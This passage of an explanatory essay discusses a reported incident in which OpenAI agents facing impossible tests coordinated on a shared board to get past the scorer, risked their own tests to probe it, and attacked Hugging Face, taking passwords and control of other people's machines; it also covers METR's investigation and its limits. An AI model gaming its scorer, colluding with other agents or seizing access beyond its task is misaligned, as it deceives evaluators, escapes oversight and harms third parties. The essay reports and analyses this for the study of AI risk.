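Agents on impossible tests were all looking for a way to get past the scorer. Unlike processor time, such a method could be shared without running out. The agents' scores apparently didn't depend on beating one another. If OpenAI had kept only the highest-scoring agents, sharing a discovery would have reduced an agent's own chance of being kept. Training may also have contributed to the cooperation, since one researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some situations. METR did not investigate how much each of these factors mattered.

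Some agents went further and risked their own tests to collect information for the group. They often had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen an answer and so expected the scorer to fail them anyway. One recruiter told an agent that had seen an answer that it had nothing to lose and could save hundreds of others. Agents with more to lose were less willing to take the risk. Agent 49903 proposed an experiment that would send information about the scorer back to the board after an agent finished. It set one up itself, but removed it minutes before submitting its answer because it thought the risk to its own test was too high.

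With no authority above them, the agents developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could claim ownership of a file or job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how long others had waited in similar cases, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and left it in charge. This arrangement is much like the ownership convention in the hawk–dove game, with an added rule for absent owners.

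The rules also failed at times. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had changed its files despite its request to hold off, and wrote that the culprit was "reckless or malign", an example of what Hobbes called diffidence. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who they were. However, METR found one that apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

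It is hard to tell how long this order would have lasted. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. The board was only a few days old and had not had to settle a serious clash of interests.

The agents also gained a great deal of power, including passwords and control of other people's machines. They seem to have wanted it for their tests. The agent that had organised much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test programs, and lost interest in the attack when they appeared not to be. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, some simply noted that their access no longer worked and waited.

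### What the record leaves out

In all these cases the owners' goals are mixed with the agents' own. A petrol station's software raises prices because the owner wants profit. OpenAI chose the tests, and its agents may have treated requests on the message board as further instructions. An agent that takes control of a resource could be following its owner's wishes, carrying out another agent's request, or pursuing a goal it acquired by accident in training, and the action can look the same in each case.

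Wikipedia is unusual in publishing nearly every edit, so Geiger and Halfaker could check an earlier study and calculate a rate. AI companies decide which incidents to disclose and how much outsiders may see. METR's team had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The team also acknowledged that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The team warned that this reliance may have made the agents look better coordinated or better behaved than they were.

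METR has asked for independent investigations after such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would examine whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Even good investigations would cover only incidents that someone noticed. Nobody publishes a count of how often deployed agents shared a machine without trouble, or had minor conflicts that no one investigated.

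There appears to be no confirmed public case of deployed AI agents competing for lasting power of their own. The closest is probably the incident at Anthropic in which Mythos 5 agents shut each other down while sharing files and a request limit, but those agents were trying to finish mathematics problems. The Hugging Face attackers acquired far more power, and mostly shared it. To confirm a case, investigators would have to show that an agent sought control beyond what its task and its owner required, that another agent sought the same control, and that the winner tried to keep it after the task ended. So far they have had few chances to see whether a winner would do this, because most agents stop running when their task ends.
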